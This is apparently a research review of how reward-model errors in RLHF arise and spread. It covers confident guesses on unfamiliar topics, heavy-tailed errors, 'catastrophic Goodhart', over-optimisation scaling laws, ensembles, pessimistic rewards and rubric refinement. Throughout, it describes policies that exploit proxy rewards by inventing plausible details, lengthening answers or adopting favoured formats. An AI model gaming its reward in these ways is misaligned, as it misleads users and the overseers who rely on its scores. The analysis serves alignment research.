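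A model trained on wrong labels doesn't necessarily learn the errors. Goel and colleagues had small models label data for larger ones across 15 language tasks. The larger models started at 75.1% accuracy on average, about four points below the small models, which had already trained on each task. After training on the small models' labels, the larger models had gained more than seven points and overtaken them. The researchers also looked at test questions that the small model got wrong but the larger model got right when trained on true answers. The larger model trained on the small model's labels still got 71.9% of these right. Gains were largest on tasks where the two models' mistakes differed most. This was ordinary training on labels, with no search for answers that the labeller would overrate. The result does show that a model can recover from a weaker labeller's errors if it already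 has the relevant knowledge, but on the rarest facts it may have none.

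## Reward model errors on unfamiliar topics

The labels reflect annotators' missed errors, even splits and preference for confident prose. If the second premise holds, a reward model trained on these labels makes larger errors on rare material, often by scoring a bad answer too high.

### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

Suppose a policy gives the right date for the village church half the time and one particular wrong date otherwise. An accurate reward model scores the right date one point higher than the wrong one. With β at 0.5, the exact solution raises the probability of the right date from 50% to 88%.

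Now suppose the reward model's error shifts the gap between the two scores by two points, towards the right date on half of these questions and towards the wrong date on the other half. After training, the policy gives the right date nearly 100% of the time on the first half and 12% of the time on the second, an average of 56%. Training has achieved little, but it hasn't made the policy worse. If the error favours the wrong date by two points on every question, the policy gives the right date only 12% of the time on all of them.

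Random errors can also do damage if the policy was mostly right before training. Suppose a policy gives the right date 90% of the time, and the reward model would score the right and wrong dates about equally except for a random error of two points in favor of one or the other. Training then lowers the policy's average accuracy to 57%. Even so, random errors give wrong answers no advantage on average. A single network answers all the questions and learns general habits from them. It won't form a habit of inventing dates if doing so raises the reward on one question and lowers it by the same amount on the next. But if inventing a date raises the reward nearly every time, the policy may learn to do it even on questions that weren't in its training.

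Theory gives a good reason to expect errors but doesn't predict their direction. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) assumes perfect labels and a reward model that fits them exactly. It expresses coverage as the share of all possible prompts that people have judged and the share of possible answers to those prompts that they have judged. Both shares are tiny, so many scoring functions fit the judged examples, and almost all of them are wrong somewhere else. But a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10^45 ten-token answers, so by this count coverage is close to zero for both cookery and canon law. The difference in accuracy between the two topics must come from how well the reward model generalises, which these shares don't measure.

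### Falling back on the average label

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, propose a mechanism that does predict the direction. They call an input unfamiliar if it requires knowledge the pretrained model doesn't have. On a familiar question, fine-tuning can build on the link pretraining has already made between the question and its answer. An unfamiliar question has no such link, but the model can still lower its training error by learning what sort of answer such questions usually get. Kang and colleagues call this an intelligent "blind guess" and argue that the model defaults to it whenever it is later given an unfamiliar question.

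A model that predicts whether answers are correct does best by predicting the average label when it can't tell correct answers from incorrect ones. If 70% of the unfamiliar training examples are labeled 1 (correct) and 30% are labeled 0, its best prediction is 0.7 for all of them. It will then give about 0.7 to the next claim it can't judge, whether the claim is true or false.

To test this, the researchers first measured how familiar each question was to the pretrained model, Llama 2 7B. They prompted the model with a few worked examples and then the question. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with short answers, they sampled 12 answers per question and counted the wrong ones. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, they used the model's probability for the correct option.

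The first experiments used question-answering models. One model was trained on a version of the MMLU data in which the correct options were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. Another was trained on a version in which the answers to unfamiliar questions were always B or C. Both models favoured the right option on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's answers moved towards an even spread over the four options, and the second's towards half B and half C. On TriviaQA, a model trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions gave that answer more often as test questions became less familiar. When a model was trained with the same number of "I don't know" labels but the labels did not depend on familiarity, its answers did not depend on familiarity either.

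The next experiment used two reward models. For both, half of the familiar training examples were correct answers and half were incorrect. The unfamiliar examples were all correct for the first model and all incorrect for the second. On both MMLU and TriviaQA, as inputs became less familiar, the first model's scores moved towards 1 and the second's moved towards 0, whether or not the answer being scored was correct. Since only the unfamiliar examples differed, this is good evidence that they determine the score a reward model defaults to on unfamiliar inputs. The labels were deliberately extreme, however, and real data would shift the scores less.

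Ordinary preference training also differs from this test because it uses comparisons, whereas Kang and colleagues' reward models learned from a label on each answer. In a comparison, an error that raises the scores of both dates for the village church equally has no effect, so a reward model can favour the wrong date only if some feature distinguishes the two answers. Confident wording could be such a feature, since raters tend to reward it. A reward model might then favour the more confident answer when comparing answers on an obscure topic, but Kang and colleagues didn't test this.

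Reward models may also make errors by favouring well-known answers. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) reports that models answering multiple-choice questions lean towards more popular options, as measured by Wikipedia page views. The correct option is often less popular than the wrong ones. In two of the datasets, more than 49% of correct answers scored below 0.1 on a normalised popularity scale. A reward model built from such a language model could overrate a famous wrong answer even if every rater had been careful. This is a guess, because the study concerns models that give answers rather than score them.

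### Biographies and plots

Kang and colleagues then trained policies against both kinds of reward model to write biographies and summarise the plots of books and films. FActScore, an automatic fact-checker, broke each answer into claims, looked them up, and counted the true and false ones. Each true claim added two points and each false one subtracted three.

Under this scoring, a claim with probability p of being true earns 2p − 3(1 − p), or 5p − 3, on average, so it is worth making only if p is above 60%. Suppose the policy adds a detail about an obscure bishop that has a 20% chance of being true. The detail's expected score is −2. A reward model that assigns an 80% probability to any claim it can't judge will score it at +1, and will give another point for the next invented detail. The overestimate grows with every unchecked claim, so short or vague answers get less of it, and it does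 not cancel out when answers are compared.

FActScore was too slow and expensive to run throughout training, so Kang and colleagues trained two reward models to predict its scores. The "standard" one was trained on answers written by GPT-3.5, and the "conservative" one on answers from Llama 2 7B, the pretrained model it was built from. Both used the same prompts and fact-checker.

The reason for the second choice is that it gives the two models the same gaps in knowledge. If Llama 2 7B has learned nothing about a bishop, its biography of him will be mostly wrong and will get a low FActScore. The reward model can't check the biography's facts either, but it learns that such biographies get low scores. GPT-3.5 is more likely to have learned the facts, so its biography of the same bishop may get a high score. A reward model that can't check those facts will then learn to give high scores to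 claims about obscure bishops.

The standard reward model greatly overestimated the true score on unfamiliar people and plots, but the conservative one did not. The table shows the average share of true claims after each kind of training.

| Task | Supervised fine-tuning only | Plus training with the standard reward model | Plus training with the conservative reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
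| Plots | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.80 |

The standard reward model still improved on the baseline, by six and nine points. Its errors weakened the training but didn't reverse it, a milder effect than the argument about rare cases might suggest. But on average, 53% or 54% of claims were true, below the 60% chance of being true at which a claim becomes worth making. A policy trained on accurate scores would have learned to leave out many of those claims.

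The policy trained with the conservative reward model made about as many true claims as the one trained with the standard reward model, and far fewer false ones. However, its answers on obscure subjects became less informative. Asked about *Sam and Friends*, an early television puppet show, the model trained only with supervised fine-tuning described a small yellow dog who lives with a boy called Jimmy. The conservatively trained model correctly mentioned puppets but wrongly called the show a series of short films.

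The standard reward model's overestimates came from accurate high scores on claims it couldn't verify, not from labelling errors. This complicates the case for hiring experts. If a genetics specialist writes excellent answers but the reward model lacks the knowledge to verify them, it may learn only to give high scores to technical detail about rare gene variants. Including plausible wrong answers on the same subjects should help by lowering the average label.

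Some of the conservative reward model's advantage may come from a closer match between its training text and the policy's writing, in both style and typical mistakes. It was trained on text from Llama 2 7B and then scored a policy built from Llama 2 7B, while the standard reward model was trained on GPT-3.5's text and then scored a policy that wrote rather differently. The biography and plot experiments can't separate this explanation from the effect of the conservative fallback. Keeping GPT-3.5's answers and changing only the mix of labels on the unfamiliar ones would have isolated that effect. The MMLU and TriviaQA tests did have this kind of control, but nobody trained a policy with those reward models.

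Llama 2 7B dates from 2023 and is far smaller than current systems, and there seems to be no published replication on a newer model. Larger models have learned more facts, so fewer topics will be unfamiliar to them, but small models still have gaps. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined confident errors and measured where the true answer ranked among the model's possible next tokens. Its median rank was 5 or 6 for well-known facts. For obscure ones it was 16 in a Qwen model with eight billion parameters and 42 in Mistral-7B, where about a third of the true answers fell outside the top 100. A reward model has an easier job because it only has to recognise the right answer, but when the right answer ranks this low, even recognition looks doubtful.

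Some facts that a model seems not to know may only be hard for it to retrieve. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) trained models on factual questions with a reward based only on whether the answer was correct. Before training, the model had failed about 18% of the training questions in all 128 attempts. Training on these questions alone produced about 83% of the gain from the full set. Facts that a model almost never recalls can therefore be the most useful to train on, if the reward is accurate.

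### What benchmarks measure

Reward model benchmarks present several answers to a prompt and count how often the best one gets the highest score. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) used four answers to each of 1,865 prompts, most of them from real users, so guessing would be right 25% of the time in most domains. The averages below cover the 21 leading reward models and model judges in its results and leave out a sixth domain, which is scored differently.

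| Domain | Average accuracy | What the reward model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Focus | 93% | Pick the answer that stays on the question |
| Safety | 92% | Tell when a refusal is appropriate |
| Factuality | 77% | Pick the answer without factual errors |
| Mathematics | 72% | Pick the correct solution |
| Precise instructions | 47% | Check a constraint such as avoiding the letter u |

Factuality is clearly harder for the reward models than staying on topic, but they did worst on precise instructions, which require no rare knowledge and are easy for people to check. For example, anyone can see whether an answer contains a "u". A low score in one domain is therefore weak evidence that rarity causes the errors.

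The factuality part probably contains few very obscure facts. Malik and colleagues had two language models judge each answer independently and kept it only if they agreed. If only one judge has the church's date right, the answer is dropped. If both have the same wrong date, the benchmark penalizes a reward model for preferring the right one. The scores also suggest that broad knowledge was not decisive. A reward model with eight billion parameters scored 84.6%, ahead of Claude Opus 4 at 82.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 75.5%. Those far larger models would probably have scored higher than it on a test of obscure facts.

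Other benchmarks filter in a similar way. *RM-Bench* (2024) took 519 factual prompts, had GPT-4o answer them, and then inserted errors to create the wrong answers. Human annotators checked that each original answer was correct and that the altered version contained an error, and only 183 prompts passed. Checks like this are likely to remove questions whose answers the annotators couldn't establish, which are the ones of most interest here.

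Malik and colleagues also used reward models to train policies, and found that results could suffer badly if the two came from different model families. This fits Kang and colleagues' advice to build both from the same pretrained model, but seems to conflict with Goel and colleagues' finding that judges are too generous to models that resemble them. The source of the labels may explain the difference. Goel and colleagues' judges had only their own knowledge, so they passed wrong answers when they shared a gap with the model they were judging. Kang and colleagues' reward model had scores from an outside fact-checker, which were consistently low where the reward model and policy shared a gap.

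Comparing languages comes closer to testing the effect of rarity. In *M-RewardBench*, Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) translated an existing English benchmark into 23 languages and ran 25 reward models on it. The questions stay the same, so changes in accuracy come from the language and the translation rather than the subject. Accuracy fell by 3% on average for language models acting as judges. It fell by more than 8% for dedicated reward models and for models trained by direct preference optimisation, and by more than 13% for the worst model. Accuracy was particularly fragile on general chat, where one dedicated reward model lost 20.8 points and GPT-4 Turbo lost 1.6.

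Reward models also did better in languages with more available text. Averaged across all the models, accuracy was highest in Portuguese (68.7%) and lowest in Arabic (62.8%). Poor translation accounts for part of the loss, since switching to a better translation system raised scores by one to three points. None of the 23 languages tested is obscure, and even Arabic, which scored lowest, has hundreds of millions of speakers. On the evidence so far, unfamiliar language makes reward models less accurate, sometimes by a lot, but they stay well above chance.

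Benchmark accuracy also doesn't show whether a reward model's errors lean in one direction. A model with 77% accuracy could be making scattered mistakes, or it could be consistently rating the longer, more confident answer higher whenever the facts are obscure. These would have very different effects in training. To tell them apart, researchers would have to sort the benchmark's prompts by how rare the topic is and then check what the wrongly favoured answers have in common.

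No reward model benchmark seems to do even the first of these. Even in the much larger literature on models that answer questions, failures on rare and specialised knowledge "remain poorly characterized", according to the survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026). The closest work is *Beyond Math and Code* (2026), which trained six models with a reward based on which names occur together in a large body of text. It split 14,267 questions into quarters by the popularity of their subjects. Accuracy rose by 12.3 points on the most popular quarter, 7.6 and 5.2 on the middle two, and 7.0 on the least popular. However, these figures describe the trained policies, which can improve less on rare subjects for reasons unrelated to the reward.

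### Why an ensemble can be confidently wrong

An older remedy is to train several reward models and combine their scores, in the hope that they make different mistakes. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested this by pretraining five language models that differed only in their random seeds, then fine-tuning each five times on the same preference data. The resulting 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. Yet when two reward models with different pretraining scored the same 16 answers, they gave their highest scores to different answers more than half the time.

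Disagreement like this means that some of the errors are random, and averaging reduces random errors. Eisenstein and colleagues used their reward models for best-of-n, which means drawing n answers and keeping the one with the highest score. On a summarisation task, the summaries picked by a single reward model of the largest size beat those of the starting policy 85.3% of the time. Averaging the scores of five models with the same pretraining raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five with separate pretraining raised it to 90%. A still larger reward model trained on the same preferences judged the summaries, which may have inflated all three results. Both ensembles required five scores for every answer, and the better one also required five rounds of pretraining.

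The ensembles did not eliminate errors that their members shared. In the preference data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected assistant answers were lists. After reinforcement learning against an ensemble, about half the policy's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length. When the reward was for factual consistency, summaries instead became shorter and left out numbers, which avoided the risk of getting them wrong. In each case, every member of the ensemble rewarded the change.

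Averaging the scores of five reward models in an ensemble more than halves the standard deviation of their independent errors but, as with a panel of model judges, does not reduce the errors they share. A more cautious rule subtracts the standard deviation of the scores from their mean, so that disagreement lowers the result. This rule doesn't correct shared errors either, because if all five models are wrong by the same amount, their scores are identical and there is nothing to subtract.

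Kang and colleagues' fallback would produce this kind of agreement. As an invented example, suppose five reward models learn from the same data, and 70% of its unfamiliar examples carry good labels. They might score a false claim in canon law at 0.72, 0.69, 0.70, 0.71 and 0.68, and a debatable claim on a more familiar topic at 0.9, 0.5, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7. Both sets average 0.70, but after subtracting the standard deviation, the canon law claim scores 0.69 and the debatable one 0.56. The ensemble therefore applies a smaller penalty to the topic missing from its training data than to the one it has some data on. Nobody seems to have tested the fallback in combination with an ensemble. Eisenstein and colleagues explain more generally that ensembles measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers, but underestimate it far from the training data, where all members can extrapolate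 in the same wrong way.

Later work has mostly tried to reduce the computing resources that ensembles need. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews several attempts, including one network with several output layers, small sets of added weights on a common base, and averages of the parameters of several reward models. These methods save resources largely by sharing more of the network. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models with the same pretraining had more errors in common, so these methods may be less useful on topics that the common base never learned.

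### Pessimism and its price

A pessimistic reward model gives low scores where the data leave room for doubt. Conservative labelling is one way to get there. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (a different Kang), do it without new labels. They take an ordinary reward model, find the answers it scores highest by best-of-n, and fine-tune it to minimise

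(score of those answers − score of reference answers) + weight × error on the human comparisons

The first part lowers the scores of whichever answers the reward model currently scores highest. The second part keeps the model consistent with the comparisons, so it can lower a score freely only where the comparisons don't contradict the change. As the scores change, other answers become the highest-scoring, and the procedure lowers their scores too.

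Xu and colleagues tested this on summarisation with models of about one billion parameters. The table shows how often a model judge chose the policy's summary over a human-written one.

| Reward model | With a KL penalty | Without a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 40.8% |

Without the penalty, training failed badly with the ordinary reward model but not with the pessimistic one. Developers normally use a penalty, however, and the pessimistic model without one scored 0.6 points higher than the ordinary model with one. Combining the penalty with the pessimistic model was worse than using either alone, which Xu and colleagues attribute to too much pessimism. The method did better in other tests. On film reviews, where the true reward was available, it scored 98.3, compared with 91.8 for ordinary training with the penalty.

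Summarisation is a weak test for rare facts, because the prompt contains the text to be summarised. The method also searches for overrated answers only on prompts in the preference dataset, so a topic missing from that dataset gets no correction of its own. Xu and colleagues prove that their policy will do about as well as any competing best-of-n policy that the dataset covers. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply to a topic such as canon law if nobody has compared answers about it.

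Pessimism on a rare topic also lowers the scores of right answers. If a reward model gives 0.2 to every specific claim it can't judge and 0.3 to an abstention such as "I don't know", training will favour the abstention even when the policy could give the right date. Losing some correct dates may be acceptable if the policy also invents fewer. Kang and colleagues' policy still made about as many true claims as the standard one, but the labels behind its reward model came from a fact-checker that could look things up.

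Training the policy cautiously is different from making the reward model cautious, and it does not guarantee less reward hacking later. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) first trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on a fixed set of preferences, varying how tightly it was held to its starting point, and then continued training with fresh samples. Reward hacking in the second stage rose steadily with the strength of the earlier constraint, although theory had predicted that it would fall. The true reward came from school mathematics problems, so this too is only indirect evidence about rare facts.

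Eisenstein and colleagues called for methods that measure directly how far an input lies from the training data. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) adapts one such method to best-of-n. The method trains one network to predict the output of another, fixed network on familiar examples. Its predictions tend to be poor on unusual inputs, so a large prediction error can be used to lower the reward. The paper proves that this improves on ordinary best-of-n in a simplified setting, which it does not present as a realistic model of language. The method may miss false answers about rare facts, because they needn't look unusual. An invented biography of an obscure bishop can have the same form, vocabulary and tone as thousands of true ones.

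## Reward errors among the highest-scoring answers

Reward models also have little feedback on some answers about familiar topics. Among many answers to any prompt, even a request for a tomato sauce recipe, a few will score far above the rest. Raters have seen few answers like these, because the answers they compare usually come from the starting policy, which seldom writes them. Training then raises the probability of these high-scoring answers the most.

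### Why the top score is usually too high

A simple model of a reward model's mistakes is

proxy reward = true quality + error

If quality and error are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution, an answer with a proxy reward (the sum of the two) of 6 has an expected quality of 3 and an expected error of 3. Both values are unusual, but the combination is far more likely than a quality of 6 with no error, or the reverse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) shows that, in general, quality's expected share of the score is its variance divided by the sum of the two variances. If the error has twice the standard deviation of quality, the expected quality at a score of 6 is only 1.2.

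Picking the highest-scoring answer is still the best policy here. Its expected quality never falls as the number of answers grows, and rises from about 1.1 with 10 answers to about 2.3 with 1,000. The expected error grows just as fast, so the score overstates quality by more.

This changes if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. A standard normal error, which is light-tailed, exceeds 6 about once in a billion draws, while an error from Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is heavy-tailed, exceeds 6 about once in 200. The table gives the expected quality of an answer at different scores when quality is standard normal.

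| Proxy reward | Expected quality, normal error | Expected quality, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 0.2 |

With heavy-tailed error, a score of 20 most likely comes from a single very large error, and the answer is probably ordinary. The t-distribution's larger variance, which is 3, explains part of the gap between the columns, but a normal error with the same variance would still give an expected quality of 1.5 at a score of 6, and 5 at a score of 20.

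Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, analyse how this affects best-of-n when quality has an upper limit. As n grows, quality climbs towards the limit if the error is normal, levels off below it if the tails of the error fall off exactly exponentially, and eventually returns to that of an answer picked at random if the error is heavy-tailed. Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the error. They call the law weak when further optimisation is useless and strong when it does harm.

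### What the KL penalty can and cannot prevent

Developers hope that the KL penalty will limit the damage from reward errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that it may not when the error is heavy-tailed. The proxy reward can then become arbitrarily high while true quality stays at the level of the starting policy, an outcome they call "catastrophic Goodhart".

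Their result for heavy tails says that if the starting policy's rewards are heavy-tailed, some policy achieves any average reward you choose, at a KL divergence as small as you choose. The proof constructs one. Pick a high threshold t, and raise the total probability of all answers scoring above t to c/t, for some fixed number c. Since these answers score more than t, they add at least about c to the average. The KL divergence is roughly

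(c/t) × log((c/t) / old probability of scoring above t)

When rewards are heavy-tailed, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the whole expression shrinks to zero as t increases.

If rewards follow the t-distribution above with c = 1, a threshold of 100 gives the top answers a probability of 1%. This raises the average reward by about 1.5, with a KL divergence of 0.08 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms). A threshold of 10,000 raises the average by the same amount with a KL divergence of 0.0017 nats. With standard normal rewards, any policy that achieved this increase would have a KL divergence of at least 1.1 nats.

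A companion theorem shows that if true quality is light-tailed, a tiny KL divergence allows only a tiny change in average quality. Nearly all the extra reward in the example would therefore be error. Neither theorem requires quality and error to be independent.

However, the theorems show only that such policies exist. The starting policy in the example produces an answer scoring above 100 about once in a million attempts, and one scoring above 10,000 about once in a trillion. Training reinforces the answers it samples, so it would be unlikely to find such high-scoring answers unless it could approach them gradually. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the outcome depends on the training process. They also note that a model with a limited answer length has a finite number of possible answers, so its rewards have a maximum and can be only approximately heavy-tailed.

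For light tails, their result is reassuring but needs more assumptions. If quality and error are light-tailed and independent, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises the best policy's expected quality without limit. The exact solution to the training objective suggests why. It contains the factor exp(reward/β), which equals exp(quality/β) × exp(error/β), and when quality and error are independent, the second factor doesn't change the distribution of quality. With standard normal quality and error, a β of one third gives an average quality of 3, an average error of 3 and a KL divergence of 9 nats. With a perfect reward model, the same quality would require only 4.5 nats, so half of the divergence comes from favoring answers with higher error, which doesn't make the answers worse.

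One way to avoid the catastrophic case is to cap the reward, but Kwa and colleagues warn that this can backfire when the true reward is itself heavy-tailed, as with a trading program that should account for huge losses. Another is to change the penalty. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces KL divergence with Rényi divergence, which gives more weight to answers whose probability has risen by a large factor. In the example, raising the threshold from 100 to 10,000 makes the KL divergence about 50 times smaller but doubles the Rényi divergence of order 2, from 4.5 to 9.1. The paper's guarantees cover a class of heavy tails lighter than those of the t-distribution. Best-of-n has a built-in limit, because it can't make any answer more than n times as probable as before.

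### Whether real reward models have heavy tails

Kwa and colleagues also tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling 7B-alpha, with seven billion. Both models scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model. The smaller model's rewards for random tokens looked roughly normally distributed, as did Starling's rewards for the Llama text. Starling's rewards for random tokens were ambiguous, with an outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. The Llama text is the more relevant test because training starts from a model that writes sentences.

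Random sampling rarely finds extreme rewards, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling would overrate. The highest-scoring sequence they found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the Llama text, but Llama would almost never generate it. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats and gain only about 0.02 points of reward. In the catastrophic case, by contrast, a policy gains a huge amount of reward with almost no KL divergence.

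The evidence therefore points to light tails, which counts against the alarming scenario. It isn't conclusive, because the researchers measured the reward but did not measure the error separately. A light-tailed sum usually has light-tailed parts, but Kwa and colleagues point out that two heavy-tailed parts could in principle cancel out. Both reward models are small and old, and the search covered a tiny fraction of the possible sequences. The Llama texts began with five random tokens, so they can't show whether tails are heavier on some topics than on others.

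More recent evidence on best-of-n is also fairly reassuring. Gui and colleagues tested whether correctness declined as n increased, using 65 combinations of task and reward model. They used public sets of 32 answers per prompt on five kinds of task that a program can check, including mathematics, science questions and code. Declines were rare and occurred only in code generation.

The researchers also had a Qwen model write 256 answers to each of a set of mathematics problems, which four reward models then scored. When the reward models saw both question and answer, no decline was statistically clear. When they saw only the answer, the correctness of one reward model's top-scoring answers to the harder problems peaked at n = 4 and fell six percentage points by n = 256. This decline mostly disappeared when the researchers kept the usual format but masked the question, so the unfamiliar format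 may have done more harm than the missing information.

Best-of-n picks an answer from the top 1% of scores nearly half the time when n = 64, but only about 10% of the time when n = 10. Gui and colleagues prove that a fault confined to the top 1% has little effect until n is around 100. They used sets of 32 answers, so they could easily have missed such a fault.

### Over-optimisation without heavy tails

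Quality can still decline when the tails are light, and researchers had measured a decline well before these results. In 2022, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI replaced human raters with a six-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores, which they called "gold", as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons, then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of them. Finally, they optimised policies against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

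The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these curves fitted the gold score well:

best-of-n: gain = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (a − b × log d)

The values of a and b depend on the reward model and the method. In the best-of-n formula, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. Gao and colleagues proposed this formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

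Larger proxies and more comparisons both reduced over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from training but didn't over-optimise more, although the researchers tested only two policy sizes. The KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. It didn't increase the gold score at a given divergence, though the researchers warn that this finding may depend on their settings.

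The labels in this experiment were correct by definition, because the answer with the higher gold score always won the comparison. Over-optimisation can therefore happen even when raters miss no errors. For the same reason, the experiment leaves out the difference between what raters choose and what people actually want, which Gao and colleagues name as its main limitation.

Independent normal errors could not have caused the fall in quality, because they only slow its rise. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to answers unlike those in the training comparisons. For example, if longer answers were always better in those comparisons, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length stops improving the answers. Kwa and colleagues similarly suggest that quality and error depend on each other, so whatever raises the error tends to lower the quality.

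Reward errors can also do harm by varying more among bad answers than among good ones. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) treats best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answers and the highest-scoring incorrect ones. As an invented example, suppose half of all answers are correct. Scores are normally distributed, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 for correct answers, and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 for incorrect ones. The reward model then scores a correct answer above an incorrect one 67% of the time. Among answers scoring above 0, 63% are correct, but among those scoring above 4, only 6% are. Scores for false answers about the village church could easily vary like this if some answers are obvious nonsense and others read like the work of a local historian.

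Gui and colleagues prove more generally that best-of-n can do worse than a random pick when error is normally distributed and largest for bad answers. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) concludes instead that dependence between quality and error does not change the nature of the effect when both are light-tailed. The example above shows that this can't hold for every kind of dependence and every measure of harm.

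*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train no separate reward model, such as direct preference optimisation. The paper used a language model's judgments as the gold standard.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of preference data, whose effect Gao and colleagues had not been able to describe neatly. According to their theory, the largest achievable gain in quality grows roughly as

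√(the smaller of log M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed. When data is the limiting factor, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the gain by only about 41%. They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, smaller proxies and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula fitted well, even when random noise had reversed a third of the labels, but for the smallest proxy a plain logarithm fitted about equally well. As in the 2022 experiment, no people labelled anything.

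The theory has an implication for rare topics that Aouad and colleagues do not pursue. Only comparisons relevant to the prompt count. The gain can't exceed 1.8 standard deviations of quality with about two such comparisons, or 4.1 with 2,000. The KL divergence that is safe for a prompt also depends on how many relevant comparisons there are. Preference training normally uses one KL penalty coefficient, β, for all prompts, so it could over-optimise answers about canon law while answers about cookery still have room to improve. How often this happens depends on how well a reward model generalises from one topic to another, which the experiments didn't measure.

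### Putting the best answers in the right order

If training concentrates on the highest-scoring answers, a reward model's average accuracy may be a poor predictor of the result. Suppose a reward model ranks answers perfectly, except that it puts the worst 1% at the very top. It will order about 98% of pairs correctly, but best-of-100 sampling will return one of those worst answers whenever the sample contains one, which happens about 63% of the time. Suppose another reward model ranks the top 10% correctly and above all other answers, but orders the others at random. It will order only about 60% of pairs correctly, yet best-of-100 sampling will almost always return the best answer in the sample.

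Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025; a different Zhang) make this argument for training with a KL penalty in *Chasing the Tail*. They assume that true quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the proxy rearranges the answers without changing the overall distribution of scores. Under these assumptions, the KL divergence depends only on β, and the policy's average quality weights each answer by exp(u/β), where u is its proxy score. With β at 0.1, answers with proxy scores in the top tenth of the range get 63% of the weight, and those in the bottom half get less than 1%.

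Zhang and colleagues conclude that over-optimisation comes mainly from errors in the high-reward region. Some of these errors do little harm. In one case they analyse, the proxy reverses the order of the best 10% of answers but still ranks them above all others. Even unlimited optimisation then leaves the policy at the 90th percentile of quality. Errors that give top scores to bad answers do much more damage.

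The policy rarely produces excellent answers, so developers have few to train a reward model on. A stronger model can write some, but the reward model may then learn that model's style. When Zhang and colleagues trained an ordinary reward model on medical answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the resulting policy did worse than one whose reward model was trained on the policy's own answers. Kang and colleagues found a similar result with biographies written by GPT-3.5.

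Zhang and colleagues' solution is a rubric for each prompt, which is a list of weighted criteria. A language model checks which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share it meets. GPT-4.1 wrote the first version of each rubric from the prompt alone. It was then given the two highest-scoring answers from a pool of candidates and added criteria to distinguish them. In some versions, the process repeated with a new top pair.

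One prompt described a girl with chills, double vision and a swollen optic disc. Two answers gave the right diagnosis, a blood clot in a vein behind the eyes, and both scored 18 out of 20. The criteria added in the revised rubric included calling for urgent imaging. Only one answer called for it, and the scores became 25 and 22 out of 27.

The researchers trained an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model with each kind of rubric. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 chose the trained model's answers over those of a stronger Qwen model. It also shows the trained model's score on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with expert-written criteria.

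| Answers used to refine the rubric | Win rate, health | HealthBench | Win rate, finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7% | 0.300 | 37.2% |
| One pair from a weaker model | 22.4% | 0.291 | 39.1% |
| One pair from a strong model | 26.5% | 0.316 | 42.2% |
| Four pairs from a strong model | 31.4% | 0.335 | 48.9% |
| Four pairs from 16 strong models | 34.4% | 0.351 | 49.6% |

In longer training runs, policies trained with the initial rubrics peaked early and then declined quickly. With the most refined rubrics, the decline came much later.

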